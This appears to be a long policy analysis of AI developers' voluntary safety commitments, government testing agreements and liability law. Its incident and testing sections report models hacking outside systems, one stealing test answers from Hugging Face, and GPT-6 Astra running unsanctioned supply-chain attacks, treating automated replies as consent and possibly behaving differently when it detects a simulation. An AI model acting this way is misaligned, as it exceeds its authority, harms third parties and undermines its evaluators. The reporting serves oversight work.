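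A company that signs the code of practice gets an easier way to prove that it complies with the Act, and perhaps a smaller fine if it doesn't comply. Under Articles 53 and 55, a provider "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. A company that does not sign must show the Commission some other adequate way of complying. Signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance, which the Act reserves for companies that follow a harmonised standard. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and must take commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount. Signing does not give a company immunity, and nothing in these articles protects it from private lawsuits.

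OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Most signed within weeks of its publication, just as the Act's duties began to apply and a year before the Commission could impose fines. The Act was already law, so the companies signed because the code was the most convenient way to comply, not to forestall legislation. They committed to outside evaluation more firmly than they had in response to any American bill. But each company still chooses its own evaluators, so the code hasn't yet produced comparable results.

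### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked of Washington

According to PPC Land, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, ending a requirement that developers report safety-test results. Two months later, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership in which the federal government would test frontier models. In return, participating companies would get liability protection, including preemption of state laws on frontier model security.

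This offer fits two of the predictions very well. Its terms were less demanding than those of the state bills of the time, and OpenAI asked for relief from those bills. The offer also added little to OpenAI's commitments, since the company had agreed to federal testing the previous August. Whether it fits the first prediction depends on whether the threat in question is federal or state law. A federal law was a remote prospect in March 2025, but state legislators were considering hundreds of bills on AI.

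Developers might have got relief from state AI laws without offering anything. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing those laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. By the following summer, several states had passed AI laws and OpenAI was offering considerably more.

On June 2, 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law. That same week, according to Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, Altman met congressional leaders, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a bipartisan draft bill. The draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

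In March 2025 OpenAI had offered to cooperate if it received legal protection, but fifteen months later it was willing to have the law require audits. According to Lehane's summary of the blueprint, the US testing centre, by then called CAISI, would get more resources and lead the testing of the most advanced models. Developers would have to undergo independent audits, report incidents, maintain strong security and protect whistleblowers.

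The request for relief became milder, but OpenAI still wanted a single national standard. Lehane wrote that federal testing could shift policy towards preventing harm, "rather than relying primarily on accountability afterward". That shift can be read as common sense, because nobody wants to wait for a disaster, but it would also suit a company that expects to be sued.

PPC Land dates Trump's executive order on AI to the same day as the blueprint, while Khan puts it a day earlier. The order created a voluntary review of "covered frontier models" before their release, which led to a federal testing framework that August. A company worried about mandatory pre-release testing might have been somewhat reassured that the review was voluntary, but OpenAI still saw the undefined process as a problem. Lehane wrote in July that the government was already testing models before it had finished the framework,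 and that developers needed "a consistent and repeatable approach".

In June, Anthropic also proposed government testing modelled on aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration must certify an aircraft design before an airline can carry passengers in it. If AI testing worked the same way, a failed test could keep a product off the market, which neither an annual audit nor a published framework does. It is hard to see this proposal as an attempt to secure weaker rules than those in a pending bill. It might hurt Anthropic less than its rivals, but it would still give a regulator power over Anthropic's most valuable products.

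### September 29, 2026

By September Congress had dozens of AI bills before it (Bullis 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The most threatening to developers was probably a draft from Senate negotiators. It would have placed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would also have overridden state AI laws, so developers would have got the relief they wanted only by accepting strict federal controls. Democrats have floated other ideas unwelcome to developers, including a House draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue them, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

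*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on September 29 that talks between Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were at a standstill and that no committee would act before the November election.

That day, Senator Mark Warner also asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. The bill would have required developers to provide access to a model 45 days before its release. Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

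Also that day, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House accord, whose formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Its text, most of which appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), sets out four layers of "controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as intended) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
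2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the outsiders, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. They accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and committed to the steps whether or not that happens.

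| | White House accord | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | The six companies that signed | The developers the statute covers, willing or not |
| What outsiders get | A look at the company's controls | Access to the model |
| When | No date in the text | 45 days before release |
| If a company breaks its duty | No legal penalty | It has broken the law |

The gap is widest in the third layer, the only one that lets outsiders in. An auditor could confirm that a company's monitoring works as designed without trying to make the model do something dangerous. The company also chooses the auditor, and under the fourth layer the findings go to the company's own board, with no requirement to publish them. A tester with access 45 days before release could find out what the model itself can do while there was still time to delay the release.

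The accord is broader in one respect, because its first layer applies during training. A deadline tied to release may come too late to catch a model that causes trouble inside the company, as several models did that summer. The accord's weakness is enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

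The companies therefore offered much less than either the Senate draft or Warner's bill would have required, as the threat explanation predicts. The other two predictions fit the evidence less well. The accord contains no request for preemption or protection from lawsuits, and the companies signed it when a federal law looked less likely than it had two weeks before. An accord with six companies takes time to arrange, so they may well have agreed to it while the Senate draft still seemed to have a chance of passing. They may also have been thinking about what Congress would do after the election. Either is plausible, but with explanations like these, almost any signing date would fit the prediction.

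Voluntary steps did little to quiet the companies' critics. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and many other groups wrote to Senate leaders. They called recent voluntary commitments a step forward but asked for binding standards, mandatory independent audits and the preservation of state laws. Unlike the consumers in Maxwell and colleagues' model, these groups kept campaigning after the companies made voluntary commitments.

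### Incidents, the president and sincere concern

The summer's incidents are a serious rival explanation. In July an OpenAI model taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers. According to Fortune (2026), the incident appears to have alarmed people inside and outside the AI companies. Anthropic then reported four cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from test environments, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own. Mascellino connects these disclosures with the accord's clause on hacking. The clause's wording is persuasive evidence for this explanation, more so than the accord's date, because a company that only wanted to placate Congress could have written something vaguer.

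Incidents and the threat of a law are not really separate causes, however. The letter from ARI and the other groups gives the summer's incidents as a reason to legislate. An incident can worry a company's staff, make a strict law more likely and embarrass the company in front of its customers, all in the same week. When that happens, dates can't tell us which of these moved the company. They are more useful when the two causes come apart:

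| Period | Prospect of a strict law | Public alarm over incidents | What developers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | High in California | Low | OpenAI and Anthropic accepted federal testing |
| March 2025 | Low in Congress, some risk in the states | Low | OpenAI offered voluntary testing for legal relief |
| June 2026 | Rising in Congress, laws passed in several states | Lower than after July's break-in | OpenAI supported mandatory audits |
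| Late September 2026 | Stalled in the Senate | High | Six companies promised outside auditors |

The July break-in can't have caused anything in the first three rows. OpenAI's support for mandatory audits is the best evidence that the threat of a law moved developers, since the company's offer grew as states passed laws and Congress began drafting one. But OpenAI is only one company, and its models were also becoming more capable over those fifteen months, which could have changed minds by itself. The last row is evidence against the threat explanation, because more companies made a joint promise than in any other row when alarm was high but the chance of a federal law had fallen, at least for the moment.

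Presidential pressure could also explain the accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes Trump as having "extracted" it from the companies. A president can make life difficult for an AI developer without any new law, and few chief executives would want to be the one who stayed away. But this president did not want strict rules. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president spoke that day in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Lyon suggests that governments turn to voluntary programmes when they can't or won't pass something stronger, and that seems to apply here. If so, the accord may have come about more because the White House wanted an alternative to legislation than because the companies feared legislation.

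The remaining possibility is that developers meant what they said about the risks, and some evidence supports this. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and proposed a demanding form of government testing, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Lehane wrote that democratic governments should make the critical decisions about frontier safety, "not solely" the companies. Experts cited by Fortune said the companies wanted the government to step in because none could credibly slow down alone without losing ground to less cautious rivals.

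A sincere company and a purely commercial one could both make that argument. In Laufer and colleagues' model, companies can gain from binding rules without caring about the public. A company's actions when safety is expensive are better evidence of its sincerity than its requests to Congress. Basu notes that on the day of the accord, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. That reporting makes OpenAI's policy papers a poor guide to its priorities, though it doesn't prove that the company's support for regulation was insincere, since large companies contain people who disagree.

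Sincere concern probably explains some of Anthropic's behaviour, because it repeatedly supported rules that would bind the company. Concern explains less of the behaviour of the companies that joined only when the president invited them. OpenAI's requests for liability protection and preemption are easier to explain by self-interest, although its later support for audits could reflect both self-interest and concern.

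### The December deadlines

The accord's text contained no dates. The companies agreed on some in early December, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
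| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping its promises |

The dates let outsiders see whether a company has done what it promised, which they couldn't do with the original text. The commitments remain voluntary. They came a month after the midterm elections, so the threat of a law could explain them if the companies expected the new Congress to be tougher on them. The meeting with the task force is a simpler explanation, though both could be true.

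An Illinois law already enacted may matter more than either. It will require annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028, and most of the accord's signatories will probably have to comply. Hiring an auditor in 2026 gives them a year or so to practise and to influence what counts as a normal audit before the requirement begins. So the promise may bring forward audits they would have had to undergo anyway.

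How much it brings forward depends on what the auditors do once they are hired, and Stan notes that they have no deadline for finishing. A company can meet the December 31 deadline by signing a contract.

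## Testing agreements with government institutes

The auditors that companies promised in the White House accord will examine controls. Government institutes in Washington and London were already testing the models themselves under voluntary written agreements, each between one developer and one institute. These testing agreements give the institute private access, so they deal with one of the harder parts of a common evaluation, persuading a company to share an unreleased product. It is less clear whether they also lead towards a shared protocol and published scores.

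### How an agreement works

The public rarely sees the terms, but official statements and testers' reports show most of the procedure.

Either the government or a company can start discussions about testing. The US testing centre is the industry's main point of contact in the federal government, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 statement from NIST, the centre's parent agency. When the Trump administration prepared a set of hacking tests that summer, it invited companies to the White House to discuss them. OpenAI's Altman had visited the week before to talk about the tests and the company's upcoming models, according to Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. The agreement is a memorandum of understanding, which usually records what both sides intend without letting either sue the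 other for breaking it.

Before a launch, the developer gives the institute access to the model, often in more than one version. NIST writes that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testing with and without safeguards shows how well the product holds up in ordinary use and what an attacker could get out of the model after getting past them. In *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, a private group that tests for biological misuse, reports receiving OpenAI's model with its normal safeguards, with the filters outside the model switched off, and with no biological safeguards.

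SecureBio got access to OpenAI's model on October 26, 2026, and sent preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated versions on November 6, SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model on November 17. Government testers may get longer, but three weeks leaves little time to run a slow test or have another evaluator check the results.

Under the American agreements, tests can run in classified environments. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce. A result can therefore reach the developer and many officials without reaching the public. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press account, the centre used to publish some of its reports but had stopped by August 2026, when Congress began asking why. The UK AI Security Institute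 (UK AISI) still publishes findings under its own name.

Neither institute seems able to delay a release through these agreements. NIST writes of "voluntary product improvements" and mentions no power to hold a model back. OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model fell short on safety, but that was the company's own decision (Young, 2026, *OpenAI pulls GPT-6.1 Astra release after model falls short on safety*). Governments can restrict a release in other ways, such as export bans. In June 2026 the United States had one on Anthropic's models and refused a British request for an exemption (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). An export ban doesn't need the developer's consent, so refusing to be tested doesn't protect a company from one.

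### The American agreements

The Trump administration kept the US testing centre's August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic but renegotiated the terms to reflect its own priorities, MeriTalk reports. On May 5, 2026, the centre added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five developers. The announcement did not include Meta.

By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. The total also includes assessments made after release, and NIST did not list the models or say what the testers found.

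The new agreements came a day after reports that the administration was considering pre-clearance of new models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The timing again suggests that the threat of regulation influenced the companies, but they had probably begun negotiating well before the reports, as in August 2024.

### The hacking tests of August 2026

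The centre made its agreements with one company at a time, whereas the hacking tests that Trump ordered that June were a single series for the most advanced American models. The White House finished writing the tests by early August, days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by their models. The tests measure a model's hacking abilities before its wider release, and developers may decline to take part, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*.

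In principle, this is the closest the United States has come to a common protocol. If the government gave every company's model the same tasks, tools and scoring, officials at least could compare the results. But the White House official who announced the tests gave Rozen no details about the metrics or how the government would report results. According to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026), the administration was still declining to make the framework public on September 9. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether Google's models faced the same test as OpenAI's.

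There is a decent argument for keeping test tasks secret, as MLCommons does. Developers could train their models on published hacking tasks, and the tasks might help real attackers. But these aren't reasons to hide the rules for scoring and reporting.

### The British institute and the White House

Britain set up its institute in 2023, and leading developers have voluntarily let it test models before release. It has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, which gets $10 million a year. But in September 2026 the British institute began losing access to new models.

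Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 early that month without submitting it to UK AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). The reason became clearer on September 24, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the US government had tested them. An official said Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure first (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The models affected included Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on September 22 (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

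The official also said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so either the Americans had finished with that model first or the policy was newer than the official implied.

The administration had dropped the request by October 11, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the *Telegraph*. The interruption was short, but it exposed a weakness in voluntary testing. Even when the developer is willing, a common evaluation that depends on access to American models also depends, at least in practice, on the American government's permission.

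### What a developer gains

Classified expertise is the one benefit a company can't easily buy elsewhere. A developer can hire excellent biologists and security engineers, but it can't give them access to secret information about weapons or foreign hackers. NIST's arrangement for classified tests makes that expertise available. The arrangement's value is hard for outsiders to judge, because the most useful results would be the hardest to publish.

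*Free testing* matters less. Taxpayers fund both institutes, but the American centre's whole annual budget would be a minor expense for OpenAI or Google.

*Early warning* is easier to document, though the best-documented case involves a private assessor. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its outer filters off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. Versions with full safeguards had already refused them all, so the fix strengthened a second line of defence. Brundage and colleagues credit the two government institutes with similar discoveries. Developers can get this benefit even if nobody publishes a score.

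*Goodwill* may be worth more than the rest combined, especially to Anthropic. Stan notes in the September article that the US government had earlier blocked the company from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. By September, Anthropic was working with the government to widen access to Mythos 5.1 at home and abroad. That gives it an obvious reason to do what the government asks, including keeping a model from British testers. Developers that hope to sell to the government also have a reason to comply.

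The last gain is test results that a developer can show customers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published for the model, has two sections on UK AISI's evaluations, one on alignment and one on monitorability, or how well an overseer can follow what the model is doing. A buyer who distrusts the company's own tests may find UK AISI's more convincing.

### What it gives up

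The developer loses some control over its most sensitive product, a model without safeguards, which would be valuable to a thief. It also uses staff time in the weeks before a launch, when it has the least to spare, and must accept the consequences of whatever happens during the test.

When a government institute's test goes wrong, developers can have their models named in public accounts of the incident, as happened after an accident at UK AISI. On July 28, 2026, the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times on several models. In 10 of those runs, an AI agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for most of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for some. Neither company sells its model in the configuration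 that the institute tested, and the institute urged readers to interpret the incident with caution.

A developer also gives up some control over publicity. It can decide which findings from its own tests to put first and how to explain them, but UK AISI may publish its findings under a heading like "GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations".

### The findings on GPT-6 Astra

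*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, which the AI Security Institute posted on September 28, 2026, describes a test of OpenAI's model. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people's programs rely on. After the summer's incidents, the institute wanted to know whether Astra would attack outside targets when a tester asked it only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. Language models simulated the whole scenario, so Astra never touched a real system. The institute also switched off OpenAI's filters against hacking to see what Astra would attempt without them.

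Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, carried out a full attack on out-of-bounds targets in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5, which was run on a smaller set of tests, never did.

The institute also reported evidence that makes the result less alarming. On the ten scenarios most likely to trigger an attack, it told the model more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Astra often asked for permission first, although it sometimes treated an automated reply as consent. It may also have behaved differently because it recognized that it was in a simulation. That possibility is only partly reassuring, because tests are harder to interpret when a model can tell them from real life.

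OpenAI appears to have kept cooperating with the AI Security Institute, even though it had good reason to stop if bad publicity drives developers away. On December 1, 2026, the institute published another study, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*. The testers had the newer model attack a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, again with its cyber safeguards disabled. Ordinary customers can't disable those safeguards, so OpenAI almost certainly helped. Access to GPT-6.2 Astra before its November release would be a stronger sign of cooperation, but it's unclear whether the institute had it.

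The White House request makes it hard to tell whether the Astra results affected OpenAI's behaviour in September. OpenAI may have known about the results when it launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna on September 22, two of the models that Kelly reported the institute would not get. It might have withheld them because the results offended it. But Anthropic also withheld models in those weeks without having had such a result, and the request explains both companies' behaviour well enough.

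OpenAI may have stayed because the result did it relatively little harm. The findings came out after the launch and concerned a version without the filters applied for customers. The published comparison was with OpenAI's earlier models, so Anthropic and Google couldn't point to a better score on the same test. Leaving right after an embarrassing report would also have drawn more attention to it. This is one case, and OpenAI might have reacted quite differently to a finding that named a safer rival.

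### A step towards a common evaluation, or a substitute?

None of these arrangements is yet a common evaluation.

| Arrangement | Do rivals face the same test? | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| US testing agreements | Unknown, since the centre signs with each developer separately | Some reports at first, none lately |
| US hacking tests | Probably, if the government applies one series to every company | Neither the framework nor a plan for reporting results, as of September 2026 |
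| UK AISI | Sometimes, as in the July challenge | Named findings and technical reports |

UK AISI's July challenge came closest to a ranking, more or less by accident. The institute ran it on models from two competing developers and reported which model was responsible for most of the incidents. That doesn't rank the models, because the one with most of the incidents may also have had most of the runs.

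These agreements are arguably a step towards a common evaluation because they build what one needs. Five American developers now deal with a single centre that already tests models with reduced safeguards. Its staff see models from several companies, so they can work out which tests are informative and which are too easy. Switching to a shared protocol would require agreeing on the rules and publishing the scores, but the centre would already have access to the models. OpenAI has also asked for a better-funded centre and a repeatable testing process, which it would have less reason to do if it wanted only easy approval.

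But the agreements may also remove a developer's reason to go further. Suppose private government testing brings a company goodwill and early warning worth 10, with drawbacks of 4 in staff time and delay, for a net benefit of 6. A common evaluation by the same institute might be worth 13, because published scores also impress customers. But it would have the same drawbacks of 4, plus 5 for exposure and the risk of a bad result, so the net benefit would be only 4. Offered both, the company would choose the private test. If only the common evaluation were on offer, the company would accept it, since a net benefit of 4 is better than none.

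With these numbers, the government decides which test the company takes. An institute that refused to test in private could get published, comparable results. The risk is that the company might not be bluffing about either option, or might value publicity less than the institute hopes. The institute would then lose its access, and the public would lose the safety fixes. A gentler course would be to keep the private tests and publish results for a few of them under a shared protocol.

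The American evidence so far favours the pessimistic view. Between 2024 and 2026 the number of developers with agreements rose from two to five, while the centre went from publishing some of its reports to publishing none. The agreements let companies say that the government tests their models, without giving customers anything they could use to compare them. The case that agreements are a step towards common evaluations is stronger in Britain, where the institute has published an unflattering result and apparently kept the developer's cooperation.

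### Whom the American testers answer to

In November 2026 the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reported that the US centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in *The Information* of a plan to move three senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The commerce secretary had invited the two men to help manage the centre six months before. Cairncross's office also asked developers to withhold models from the British.

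The centre was in a weak position to resist. In April its new director, a former Anthropic employee, lost the job after four days. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of the parent agency has been filling in since.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the industry, though no one has shown that it has changed a result. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. The centre's earlier independence is also easy to exaggerate, since it sat inside the Commerce Department and had already renegotiated its agreements to follow the commerce secretary's directives.

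If the centre were less independent, goodwill would matter more to a developer, because the people receiving the results would be closer to those who decide on export bans and executive orders. Classified expertise and early warning would stay about as useful. But a favourable result would impress customers less, particularly foreign ones, and a legislator could reasonably ask whether the company got it by pleasing the president.

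Developers might become more willing to sign testing agreements while the results became less informative. This would harm common evaluations more than private testing, because a company that accepts a public ranking has to trust whoever compiles it. The software publishers who refused to let a rival platform's allies rate their games had a similar worry. Anthropic, which has already faced an export ban, would have more reason than most developers to hesitate before letting the White House publish a ranking that includes it.

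## Test results as a legal defence and as evidence for the other side

Test results may end up in court, whoever ran the test. In the United States, someone who sues a company can demand its relevant records before trial, in a process called discovery. A developer that took a common test might use the result to persuade a jury that it was careful, but the plaintiff might use the same result to argue that the developer knew about a danger and released the model anyway.

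### Negligence and industry custom

To win a negligence case, a plaintiff has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it fell short of the standard of care (what a court expects a reasonable company to have done), and that this caused their injury. American law has no list of the tests a reasonable AI developer runs, so a court would probably look at what other developers do.

Following industry custom helps a company's defence but doesn't settle the case. *The Tj Hooper* (Hand, 1932), an opinion for a federal appeals court in New York, concerned two tugs that each lost a coal barge in a gale off New Jersey in March 1928. The evening radio forecast would probably have persuaded the tugs' masters to shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater, as four other tows had done. But the only radios on board were the masters' own, and they didn't work.

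Hand held the tugs liable even though their owner could point out that only one company on the coast supplied its tugs with radios. Radios were cheap, worked reasonably well, and gave crews warnings they could get no other way. Hand wrote that common practice is usually a good guide to what is prudent, but that an industry "never may set its own tests, however persuasive be its usages".

Suppose two of seven AI developers take an inexpensive common test, and the test would have exposed a weakness that later hurt someone. A court could find the other five careless, even though they are the majority. Even if all seven take an easy test, a court could decide that a reasonable developer would have done more. The plaintiff would have to show that the test would have prevented the harm, which is harder with a benchmark score than with a storm forecast.

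A custom can also count against a company before everyone has adopted it. In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), a New York case reproduced in Open Casebook's *24 B. Supplemental Chapters*, a tenant sued over injuries from a bathtub enclosure made of ordinary glass. He offered evidence that shatterproof glass was becoming standard. The court allowed juries to consider such evidence but left them to decide whether the custom was reasonable.

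Hand later expressed reasonable care as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the chance of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. A test that would remove a 1% chance of a $500 million disaster is worth $5 million, so a company should run it if it costs $2 million. Courts rarely have numbers this good, and nobody has them for AI disasters.

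### Evidence, presumptions and safe harbours

Passing a common test before releasing a chatbot can give its developer one of three degrees of protection in court if, for example, the chatbot later gives a teenager dangerous advice.

- If the result is only *evidence of care*, the developer shows it to the jury. The plaintiff's lawyers reply that the test was too easy, and the jury decides how much it is worth.
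- If the law attaches a *presumption* to the test, the court assumes that the developer took reasonable care. The plaintiff can still win, but has to bring evidence of carelessness strong enough to overcome the assumption.
- If the law creates a *safe harbour*, the developer avoids liability by meeting the stated conditions. The plaintiff may lose even with good evidence that the company was careless.

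A frontier developer facing a negligence suit in the United States can usually count on only the weakest of these protections. The main proposals for stronger ones have got little further than committee.

### The argument for testing and the argument against

A common test could lower a developer's liability in three ways. A jury has reason to trust a test that the developer did not design. If its main rivals took the test too, the developer can say that it followed industry custom. Testing may also uncover a fault in time to fix it before anyone is hurt and sues.

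But testing creates a record that a plaintiff can use. If a test uncovers a danger and the developer releases the model without fixing it, the plaintiff no longer has to argue that the company should have foreseen the harm. Proof that a company knew of a danger and ignored it can also lead to punitive damages on top of compensation.

A common evaluation creates a legal risk that a private test does not, because it lets plaintiffs compare developers. In many American states, somebody who sues over a product's design has to show that a safer design was feasible, and a competitor's better score under the same protocol is strong evidence of that. The results therefore help the top-scoring developer defend itself, but they also help anyone suing the developer at the bottom.

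After *The T.J. Hooper*, a court can treat a developer's failure to test as carelessness in itself, so a lawyer would be rash to advise that not testing at all is safer.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has injured someone who sues the developer. If the developer ran no test, a court finds it at fault with probability 50%. If it ran a test and fixed everything the test found, the probability falls to 30%. If the test produced a damaging finding that the developer left unfixed, it rises to 80%. When *u* is the chance that a test leaves such a finding,

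*chance of fault after testing = 30% × (1 − u) + 80% × u = 30% + 50% × u*

This is less than 50% only if *u* is below 40%.

| Chance of an unfixed finding | Chance that the court finds fault | Expected damages on a $100 million claim |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 50% | $50 million |
| 10% | 35% | $35 million |
| 40% | 50% | $50 million |
| 60% | 60% | $60 million |

The threshold depends heavily on the example's other assumptions. If a developer that fixes its findings also faces a third fewer lawsuits, the threshold rises from 40% to 50%. If an unfixed finding doubles the damages because the jury punishes the company for ignoring it, the threshold falls to about 15%. These probabilities are invented, and a real company's lawyers would have trouble estimating any of them. Even so, testing reduces liability on average for a company that expects to be able to fix what it finds.

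Developers therefore have a reason to test in private before testing in public. Suppose a developer that goes straight to a public test has a 50% chance of an unfixed finding, because the results appear before it has had time to fix any problems. Its chance of losing in court is then 55%, higher than if it had not tested. If it first takes the same test in private and spends two months on repairs, the chance of an unfixed finding might fall to 10%, and its chance of losing to 35%.

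Private results are also less likely to reach court. A plaintiff can demand them, but may not know what to ask for or may settle first. If an unfixed private finding reaches court only half the time, the average chance of fault after such a finding is 65% instead of 80%. Testing then remains better for the developer than not testing until the chance of an unfixed finding exceeds 57%.

Some companies go further and have their lawyers commission the work, hoping that the rules on confidential legal advice will keep the report out of court. This can be bad for safety. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that after a cyberattack, lawyers provided by the victim's insurer sometimes stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the victim, because written findings could be evidence of negligence. This reduces the company's legal risk,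 but the company doesn't learn how the attackers got in.

AILuminate's unpublished practice test suits a cautious legal department. Such a department has reason to object to pre-release tests whose results arrive a few days before launch, because they leave the developer little time to fix problems. A tester that wants developers to agree to publication could first give them a fixed period to make repairs, as security researchers commonly do with software bugs.

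### OpenAI's tests in court

Plaintiffs have begun to use a developer's tests against it. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August, and both sides have relied on the testing of GPT-4o, the model Adam used.

The family's *First Amended Complaint* quotes scores that OpenAI itself had published. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it released a safety document that included results for the older GPT-4o. In the category for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o had a success rate of 100% with single prompts but 73.5% in conversations with several turns, which are closer to how people use a chatbot. The family argue that OpenAI had tested the model almost entirely with isolated prompts and so "manufactured the illusion of perfect safety scores".

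OpenAI presumably published the lower figure to show that the new model was better than the old one. It did so four months after Adam's death, so the figure can't prove that OpenAI knew about the weakness in time. It better supports the claim that a more careful company would have run the realistic test earlier. The family also claim that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch a day before Google, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted longer. They base this on press reports and employees' statements. They also quote a blog post from the day they first sued, in which OpenAI admitted that safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

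In its defence against claims over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI said in a court filing that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release (1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*). It also denied that ChatGPT caused the death and said the chatbot had urged the teenager, Adam, more than 100 times to seek help (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)).

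A common test might not have helped OpenAI much here. AILuminate graded GPT-4o as Good, but it also tests one prompt at a time, so the family's lawyers could make the same objection to that grade. A developer that wants to use a test in court therefore has some reason to prefer a hard and realistic one, if it expects to pass.

Other plaintiffs have copied the approach. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) repeats the allegation about the single week of testing and uses a warning from a former OpenAI safety leader to argue that the company knew its product was dangerous. By February 2026 the San Francisco court was coordinating twelve ChatGPT cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

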